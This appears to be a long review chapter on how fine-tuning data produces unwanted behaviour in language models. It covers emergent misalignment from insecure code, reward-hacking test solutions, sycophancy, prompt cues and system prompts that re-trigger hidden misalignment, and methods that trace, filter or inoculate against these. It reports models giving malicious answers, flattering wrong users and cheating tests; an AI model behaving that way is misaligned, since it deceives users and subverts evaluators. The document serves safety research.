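Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the target response contains a security hole with no warning about it. They then asked the model about other topics, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original GPT-4o never did, and about 6% of the time on a broader set of questions fixed in advance. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the misaligned behaviours. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o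 and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, which made the responses match the requests. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Because the second dataset contained the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the misalignment that the original dataset caused.

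Betley and colleagues suggested that the user's request matters because asking for insecure code gives the assistant a reason other than malice to write it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that an assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would write insecure code 90% of the time, and a helpful one would do so by accident 1% of the time. After seeing one insecure answer, the observer should raise the chance of malice to 48%. But if the user asked for insecure code, a helpful assistant would also write it 90% of the time, so the chance stays at 1%. Training could have a similar effect, even though a language model doesn't carry out this calculation, if the easiest way to make the insecure code more probable is to make the model act like a malicious assistant.

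Dubiński and colleagues later found a weakness in the classroom result. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same classroom data and put the usual questions inside a message about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when asked the questions normally. A model trained on secure code gave almost none either way. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%.

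### Diluting and reversing the damage

Fine-tuning data rarely consists entirely of bad examples, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat responses in different proportions. They asked the usual questions with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers.

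| Model and share of insecure code | Usual questions | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the usual questions, making a tenth of the data harmless seems to eliminate misalignment. With the Python instruction, cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% barely reduces GPT-4o's misalignment, and some remains even when only 5% of the data is insecure.

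A model can fit both kinds of data by behaving badly only when a prompt looks like a coding request. Khayrallah and Koehn's translation system similarly learned to write French mainly for one kind of text.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. Afterwards, 8.7% of the model's answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip.

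With the Python instruction, the average rate rose with the share of insecure code, but the rate for some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Training extra models with different random seeds confirmed that this was not chance. A test with only a few questions could therefore make a dataset look safer than it is.

Training on good examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing them in with it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 helpful chat responses. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included the Python instruction. The remaining misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The two insecure-code experiments used different amounts of data, so the comparison is rough. Good examples may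 help more at the end because mixed data keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour until training stops. Dang and colleagues saw a similar benefit from training on unknown facts before known ones.

### Tags for noisy and synthetic data

If models tie bad behaviour to cues in the prompt, developers can add a cue on purpose during training and leave it out when people use the model. Translation researchers had already done this with back-translated pairs, whose source sentences are machine-written. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) put a special token in front of every machine-written source. Adding random noise to these sources had improved earlier systems, and they argued that the noise helped mainly by showing the model which sources were machine-written. Their tag worked as well as noise for English–German and better for English–Romanian.

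Filippova (2020) used the same idea against hallucination in *Controlled Hallucinations*. She used the WikiBio dataset, which pairs tables of facts about people with the openings of their Wikipedia biographies. These openings often contain facts missing from the table. She estimated how much of each target the table failed to support and added a label for that level to the input. At test time she always used the label for the lowest level, which made the output more faithful to the table. Unlike filtering, this kept all the training data.

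The effect follows from the loss. In the earlier example, 30% of the training headlines mention a day that the article doesn't give. If those headlines carry a tag, that frequency splits into two parts:

$$0.30 = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.$$

The loss is now lowest for a model that adds a day whenever it sees the tag and never otherwise. But someone first has to find the 30% of examples that need the tag, and a tag can't separate a good habit from a bad one if every target contains both.

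### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two groups introduced a method that needs no sorting. In separate papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) kept the targets unchanged but added an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training prompts. They removed the instruction at test time.

Tan and colleagues' simplest test used maths problems whose solutions were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals, although it had seen no English solutions in training. An instruction to use capitals had the opposite effect.

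The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it, and the instruction worked on all three. One dataset contained insecure code, and another contained answers that exploited the way a task was scored. The third only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, so even harmless targets can make a model misaligned. One instruction that worked on the insecure code mentioned flawed code, and a similarly worded placebo that left this out did not help.

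*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports the same pattern in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. A strong instruction cut the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that asked for the trait worked better than placebos.

In Tan and colleagues' tests, training with an instruction that asked for malice in general stopped the misalignment from spreading, but the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

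Training prompts that ask for the narrow habit can also reduce it. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that just returned the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test, the model later wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, even though every training solution was a cheat. The researchers think the model still learned from those solutions to follow instructions and write valid Python.

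Developers already use the method on commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in reinforcement learning for production.

### A user who is always right

Even a dataset with no wrong answers can teach a model to agree with wrong users. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on problems about the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. In some examples the user asked for the answer. In others the user proposed a correct answer and asked whether it was right, so the target response always confirmed it.

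The model got better at these problems and at a related kind of arithmetic. It also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, even to questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This tendency spread to other maths and, more weakly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

The form of the targets probably made this worse. In one example, the user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32, and the target begins with "Excellent work!" before working through the steps. To praise only correct answers, a model would have to check them before writing its first word. Always praising gives the same low loss on this data and is much easier to learn.

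Wichers and colleagues used 1,000 examples of this kind, in all of which the user proposed an answer, and averaged each result over at least five training runs. Their results depended heavily on the wording of the added instruction.

| Instruction in the training prompts | Effect on agreement with wrong users |
|---|---|
| "The above solution is correct." | Reduced |
| "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | Reduced |
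| "Respond as if the above solution is correct." | Much less effective |
| Say that the user is correct | Poor |
| Praise the user | Mostly unchanged or increased |
| "Answer in English." | Poor |

The instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but the model kept agreeing with the user without it. The method can therefore remove the trait named in the instruction and leave a closely related one. Most of the effective instructions lowered accuracy slightly on the greatest-common-divisor problems. None of the seven warnings added only at test time, such as a note that the user might be wrong, helped much.

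A model that stops agreeing with users' mistakes doesn't necessarily start correcting them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) rebuilt the test to rule out shortcuts and tried 16 instructions in two positions. Placing them after the user's message worked better, cutting agreement with wrong users by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3. But whatever the instruction, the model rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one in fewer than 0.6% of its responses. Instead it refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

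Wichers and colleagues' main measures could have missed this failure, because they counted only agreement on questions with a wrong proposal and accuracy on questions with no proposal. The failure is understandable, since none of the training examples shows how to correct a user, and an instruction that discourages agreement can't make up for that.

Adding such examples helps only if they are close enough to the problem. Azarbal and colleagues found that corrections about other subjects, such as capital cities, did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers to greatest-common-divisor problems, while corrections of those problems did. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original output probabilities on the added examples worked better than just mixing them into the training data. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty in self-distillation, which protected known facts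 during fine-tuning. Results in the arithmetic experiment varied widely between runs.

### Why the instruction helps

Both groups that introduced inoculation prompting think the instruction leaves the model less to learn. The cross-entropy loss pushes up the score of a target token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If a model gives the next token of a cheating solution a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. If an instruction to cheat raises that probability to 90%, the push is 0.10.

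Wichers and colleagues turned this idea into a rough formula. Let $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ be the strength of a trait before and after training, measured without the instruction. $T_{\text{data}}$ is its strength in the targets, and $T_{\text{asked}}$ is how strongly the untrained model shows it when instructed. Then

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{asked}}),$$

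where $k$ measures how much of the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the untrained model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery, the targets score 90, and the model scores 80 when told to flatter. With $k = 0.9$, training raises its ordinary score by 9 points, to 19. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to about 90.

In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was usually close to 1. The formula also helps explain why one experiment by Wichers and colleagues failed. They wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness from responses that showed both. When they asked for playful responses during training, the model learned neither trait, because playful responses are often empathetic too and the instruction had already brought out both.

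In four experiments, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted trait before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the instructions to cheat helped Qwen 2 7B even though they had not made it cheat at all before training.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer a different explanation. A model may tie everything it learns to any fixed phrase in its training prompts, so that removing the phrase weakens both good and bad habits. In some of their experiments, irrelevant sentences suppressed traits too, and one such sentence reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. In another experiment, with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant sentences suppressed neither habit.

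They also replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrased versions, which are harder to use as a single cue. This often brought back the wanted habit, but usually brought back the unwanted one too. With insecure code, rephrasing removed the protection completely. They used weaker models, and they trained each version only once, so individual results may be due to chance. They conclude that the effect accounts for part of the benefit in some experiments, but can't say how much.

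In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" advice, such as how to manipulate people. They located a direction in the model's internal activations that separates evil responses from harmless ones, then measured how strongly the gradient pushed the activations in that direction at the start of training.

| Added to the training prompts | Average loss per token | Push in the evil direction | Evil score after training (0–100) |
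|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Neutral instructions | 3.83 | 0.0145 | about 87 |
| Instructions to be evil | 3.36 | 0.0023 | 31.6 |

The instructions to be evil lowered the loss and removed most of the push, as the first explanation predicts. Neutral instructions did not lower the loss and gave almost no protection, so a fixed phrase alone was not enough here.

But the smaller push does not seem to cause the protection. When Grant and colleagues removed that part of the gradient without adding any instruction, the model became just as evil. When they removed it while training with the instruction, the protection remained. The lower loss fits the idea that the instruction explains the bad targets, but they did not measure whether the loss fell on the evil words in particular. They say a complete account is still missing.

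Their other results suggest that models also tie the trait to the training prompt. When models were trained on sycophantic responses, a single fixed instruction cut the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while drawing at random from three instructions cut it only to 41.1. Changing the system prompt at test time also removed most of the evil behaviour left after training with the instructions. An instruction that describes the trait probably reduces what the model has to learn and gives it a cue to associate with the trait.

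### When the trait comes back

If a model learns to associate a trait with a cue, the cue can later bring out that trait. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring out misaligned answers.

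In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers about personal details, such as a favourite composer, that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without an added instruction gave their name as Hitler in 31% of responses to prompts in the same format as those examples. When the training prompts included "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never did. But when Dubiński and colleagues included that instruction when testing the models, the rate was close to 100%. Many responses also gave the name when the test instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different training instruction worked better, and the name returned only with very similar prompts.

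*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring a trait back more strongly when they produce internal activations closer to those of the training instruction. Similarity between activations predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts, which helps explain why a harmless-looking prompt can trigger the trait.

Using a model's own responses as targets can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers with an instruction to give them. When another model had written the answers, repeating the instruction at test time made about 22% of GPT-4.1's answers to other questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was about 12%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had an effect. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not reliably help. Adding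 written reasoning to the targets also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Gautam and Shah (2026) report that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with or without a cue, reduces the misalignment that returns with the cue and takes few resources.

Developers also have to know which trait to name. It is easy to notice that no users in the arithmetic data are wrong, but Azarbal and colleagues warn that subtler biases might be harder to deal with. For example, few of the preference pairs that made OLMo-3-7B sycophantic showed the trait openly. A developer could still find the trait by testing a trained model and then train again with a suitable instruction. But Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether this would work with preference pairs.

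A general instruction might cover traits that nobody has identified. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked even on the unpopular tastes, where few people would have expected malice. But in Riché and Warncke's experiment with insecure code, an instruction that described general misalignment failed, while one that asked for insecure code worked.

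## Finding and removing the pairs behind a behaviour

When tests show that a model has an unwanted trait, its developers can search for the training pairs that caused it, remove them and retrain the model. Researchers call this search data attribution. The most direct method would be to leave out one pair at a time, retrain and see what changes, but a dataset of 378,000 pairs would need 378,000 training runs. Practical methods score every pair by its estimated contribution to the trait, and researchers check the scores by removing the highest-scoring pairs and retraining once. In one preference dataset, removing 8% of the pairs this way cut a harmful behaviour by almost two thirds. In another experiment, for most of the model's habits, removing the highest-scoring 10% of fine-tuning examples worked no better than removing examples at random.

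### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example from gradients, without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them from statistics to modern machine learning and used them to find dataset errors, among other things. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a number $\phi$ that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. Compute its gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises $\phi$ fastest.
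2. Compute the gradient of the training loss on the example $z$. Training on $z$ moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
3. Allow for the rest of the data. Some parameter changes would raise the loss on many other examples, so training resists them. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures this resistance.
4. Combine the three:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z).$$

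A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the behaviour, and that removing it should weaken the behaviour.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and raising either one increases $\phi$ equally, so the gradient of $\phi$ is $(1, 1)$. Example A has the loss gradient $(-2, 0)$ and example B has $(0, -2)$. If the Hessian has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, A has an influence of 0.2 and B has an influence of 2. Their loss gradients are the same size, but A has less influence because changing the first parameter raises the loss on the other data ten times as much as changing the second by the same amount.

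The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC and was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. Methods that need less compute leave out the Hessian and compare only the directions of the two gradients.

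Researchers disagree about how well these methods work for language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors and to fine-tuning that may not have converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour.

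### Judges and probes

A language model can also act as a judge, scoring each training example against a description of the behaviour. For a preference pair, it scores both responses, and the pair's score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the chosen response gets 80 out of 100 for harmfulness and the rejected one gets 5, the pair scores 75. A judge doesn't need access to the trained model, but it is unlikely to detect a trait that the text doesn't show.

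A probe looks for the behaviour in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, developed a version for preference pairs:

1. Collect prompts to which the model responds differently before and after DPO.
2. Run both responses through the model from before DPO and average its activations over each response.
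3. Subtract the average for the old response from the average for the new one. The mean of these differences over all the prompts is the behaviour vector $b$.
4. For each training pair $i$, subtract the average activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one, which gives a vector $d_i$.
5. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

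A pair scores highly if its chosen response differs from its rejected one in the same way as the model's new responses differ from its old ones. Suppose there are only two activations, one that rises when a response complies with a harmful request and one that rises with length. Suppose also that $b = (1, 0)$. A pair whose chosen response complies and is slightly longer might have $d = (2, 1)$ and score 0.89. If the chosen response instead refuses and is slightly longer, $d$ might be $(-2, 1)$, which gives a score of −0.89. If the responses differ only in length, the score is 0.

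### Persona vectors and Concept Influence

Xiao and Aranguri's probe builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or "evil". Researchers find it by comparing the average activations for responses that show the trait with those for responses that don't. They can then use it to screen data before training, with a score called the projection difference:

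$$v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big].$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, $a$ is the average activation over a response, $y$ is the target and $y'$ is the model's own response to the same prompt. The score subtracts the measurement for the model's own response because a target can change a model only where the two differ. A target that measures 6 along the vector scores only 0.5 if the model's own response measures 5.5. A milder target that measures 4 scores 4 if the model's own response measures 0.

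Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connected this score to influence functions. Their method, also called Concept Influence, measures the behaviour $\phi$ by how strongly a test prompt activates the persona vector, instead of by the probability of one particular answer. They showed that the projection difference roughly approximates the influence computed this way, but ignores the Hessian and how activations depend on the parameters. The vector filter is an even simpler score that also leaves out the model's own response.

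Measuring influence on a trait, rather than on one answer, makes the results depend less on shared words. One fine-tuned model gave a violent answer to a question about revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence, which measures the trait, traced it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

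Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned small models on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait more than ordinary influence functions did. The two simpler scores, the vector filter and the projection difference, were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but less reliable when it consisted of mathematical mistakes. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference 142 seconds, while the two gradient methods took nearly 20 minutes each, not counting the time to compute the Hessian.

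The researchers also tested the scores on real chat data. OASST1 is a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people, of which about 2–3% is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained it on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked as safest, it still scored 67 for instruction-following but only 0.8 for "evil".

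The filter therefore discarded 95% of the data to avoid a small toxic part, and most of what it discarded must have been harmless. The "evil" score also rose with the amount of training data, so using less data probably explains some of the improvement.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri tested their probe on a fault that arose by accident. After supervised fine-tuning, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it often complied with them. They built the probe from 150 prompts that showed this change and used it to rank the 378,000 preference pairs in the DPO data. They then changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the same starting model. The table shows how much each change reduced harmful responses to 120 similar prompts from real conversations.

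| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from four source models | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs did not noticeably affect the model's mathematics or instruction following, though it refused slightly more harmless requests. The probe worked better than a judge or a gradient-based method when the researchers removed this many pairs, but worse than both when they removed far fewer.

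The effect of the swap suggests that many of the pairs had the wrong labels. Removing a pair eliminates its push towards complying, while swapping its labels reverses it. If the 30,000 pairs push towards complying with a strength of 60 and the remaining data with a strength of 20, removing the pairs leaves a push of 20 towards complying, but swapping their labels leaves a push of 40 towards refusing. Swapping should therefore work better when the chosen responses comply with harmful requests and the rejected ones refuse. The researchers found this pattern when they read the highest-ranked pairs.

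The swap doesn't prove that every label was wrong, because reversing any pair that favours complying should make the model refuse more, even if the request was harmless and complying was correct. The swap also slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, so it may have reversed some useful labels. Some of the lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite fault, such as one whose chosen response refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The labels for borderline requests seem to have been inconsistent rather than always favouring compliance.

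Twenty language models had written the responses, and GPT-4o had graded them to decide which one in each pair to mark as chosen. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four models whose chosen responses appeared most often among the highest-ranked pairs, and removed every pair that included a response from any of them. This gave the largest reduction in the behaviour, but it probably also removed the most data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include a response from at least one of those four. The ranking methods also disagreed about which four models to remove.

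Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the probe, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge. These figures leave out the search for the 150 prompts, which the probe and the gradient-based method used but the judge did not need. For that search, the researchers started with 8,000 prompts, wrote each in two versions, and sampled 100 responses to each version from each of two models, for a total of 3.2 million responses.

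### Habits that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to remove more ordinary habits from OLMo 3 7B. They started from a version that had finished mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it on 25,000 SFT examples, about 1% of the official data. They then studied seven habits that were stronger after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
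- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical theories
- leaning towards liberal political views
- leaning towards the views of the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else.

A judge, a probe, activation-based methods and EK-FAC were each used to score every example for each habit. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of examples worked no better than removing a random 10% for any habit except refusal, and removing the top 25% did not help much more. Filtering with a probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant.

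Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing 10% of the data should have been more than enough to eliminate them, yet the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. The researchers also stripped every bold marker from the training data, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall.

To check that the scoring methods could at least find a known cause, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which can make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

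| Method | Share of the harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation-based | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The judge removed the bad behaviour entirely, because reckless advice is easy to recognise in the text. EK-FAC found slightly more of the harmful examples than the activation-based method but left twice as many misaligned answers. The result evidently depends on which harmful examples a method removes, as well as how many.

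In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made hardly any difference.

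The influence rankings did not transfer well between models. For bad career and educational advice, some models' influence scores were even negatively correlated. A list of harmful pairs compiled with one model may therefore be a poor guide to what another model will learn from them.

### Concentrated causes, diffuse causes and older habits

Filtering worked in the OLMo 2 experiment and mostly failed in Rosser and Lee's, but in both it changed how a model responded to harmful requests, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The habits that filtering didn't change may have had causes that no filter could isolate, either because the causes were spread over most of the data or because the model already had the habits before fine-tuning.

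| Cause of the habit | Removing the top-scoring examples | Fine-tuning only on unrelated data | The model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples | Large reduction | Habit absent | Habit absent |
| A weak signal in most examples | About the same as random removal | Habit present | Habit absent |
| Earlier training | About the same as random removal | Habit present | Habit appears once the model acts as an assistant |

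Refusal fits the first row of the table. It did not increase when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. The model began to refuse again when they added back the quarter of the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal.

The other habits all appeared after training on coding problems alone, though bold type and validating feelings were less common than after training on the full sample. Programming exercises seem unlikely to teach a model to lean liberal or present both sides of an argument. The model had probably learned these habits earlier, and any training that made it act as an assistant brought them out.

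Comparing the model with its earlier version is difficult because the earlier version often strayed from the question. Only 14.5% of its answers were usable, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee made a second comparison that counted only usable answers, and a third in which they started the model's reasoning with "Okay,". Each adjustment brought the earlier version closer to the fine-tuned one, and for some habits the difference disappeared. The developers had already included the Tülu 3 examples in the mid-training data before reusing them in the SFT data.

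Validating feelings is harder to explain. A clear difference remained after these adjustments, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the habit, yet removing the most relevant examples did not weaken it. Removing 10% of the data worked better for this habit when the researchers started from a version of the model that had not been through mid-training. A model may learn a whole assistant character at once, so that thousands of examples showing other traits of that character also teach it to validate feelings. Rosser and Lee favour an explanation of this kind but have not confirmed it. Their fine-tuned model was much weaker than the official one, which gave usable answers 98% of the time.

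Blank and colleagues found that removing the 60,000 preference pairs a probe ranked highest did not make OLMo-3-7B less sycophantic, which suggests that the cause is spread over many pairs. But a signal spread over many examples can still be concentrated in a few tokens. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to find which part of a dataset of number sequences passed on a teacher's favourite animal. For a Qwen model whose teacher preferred dogs, the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest had the same effect as the whole dataset.

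Removing whole sequences was less effective, presumably because the important tokens were scattered across many of them. The method was also unreliable, working less well for elephants than for dogs in the same model, and ranking whole sequences hardly worked in OLMo 3 except for dogs. A simpler method, which looked for the tokens on which teachers with different favourite animals would disagree, worked better in most cases. But a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for won't have such teachers to compare.

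If earlier training data causes a habit, the remedy is to filter that data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from the pretraining data. This greatly reduced the models' medical ability, and for the largest models the loss was comparable to a 7,000-fold cut in computing power. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. A manner of speaking is harder to remove than medical knowledge, because a model can pick it up from unrelated material such as programming exercises.

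### Auditing preference data before training

Attribution normally starts after a model has gone wrong, but developers can also examine a dataset before they use it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, developed an audit that predicts what a model will learn from preference pairs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The audit has four steps:

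1. Record which features are active in the two responses of each pair, and group features that tend to occur together into concepts.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, without looking at the labels.
3. In each group, measure how much more often each concept appears in the chosen response than in the rejected one.
4. Subtract the same measure for the rest of the dataset, so that general differences such as length don't dominate.

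Suppose that in a group of pairs about dangerous requests, only the chosen response refuses in 20% of pairs and only the rejected response refuses in 50%, a difference of −30 percentage points. If the difference in the rest of the data is +5 points, refusal in this group scores −35, and the audit predicts that training will make the model refuse such requests less often.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the audit on Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. The audit's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed during DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate for other prompts. A second version of the audit, which looks for behaviours tied to particular groups of prompts, was less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$). Many of these groups contain only about 0.1% of the data,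 which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

The audit found pairs that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO. Xiao and Aranguri had found the same kind of fault in the OLMo 2 data. The second version of the audit also found pairs that rewarded flattering replies to speculative physics ideas, and pairs that rewarded invented links to resources on sensitive topics.

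Removing the unsafe pairs only prevents a model from learning from them. Bhalla and colleagues got better results from reward shaping, which keeps the pairs but subtracts the unwanted concept from the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y).$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. A large enough $\lambda$ pushes the model away from the concept instead of just cancelling what the data would have taught it. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting suppressed traits that the researchers had planted in the data, but did not consistently improve how the models handled harmful requests.

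Filtering and reward shaping also removed most of the extra bold type, tables and emoji that DPO had added, usually with little loss of accuracy. Formatting can therefore sometimes be filtered out, even though Rosser and Lee failed with bold type. But Bhalla and colleagues wanted only to return to the level before DPO, and the model may already have had the habit then. Reducing one kind of formatting often reduced the others too, which suggests the model had learned them as a single style.

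Sycophancy was harder to correct. Llama-3.1-8B already scored high on standard sycophancy tests before DPO, and stronger reward shaping only brought its score back to about that level. A very strong correction lowered general accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. Corrections aimed at flattery about physics gave a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

An audit can also show which parts of a dataset need different treatment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable responses in Chatbot Arena was 7.8 percentage points when little depended on the user's claim and 16.3 points when a lot did. In Anthropic's data, the preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. They recommend checking such groups separately and reweighting them before training, so that training doesn't reward agreement where users need correction.

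Another approach is to record the reason for each label. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model answer fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the response was a refusal. They then applied eight written rules to the answers to reach a verdict. For example, refusing a history question about a sensitive topic counts as unjustified if the user hasn't asked how to do anything. Anyone who doubts a label can see which answers and rule produced it.

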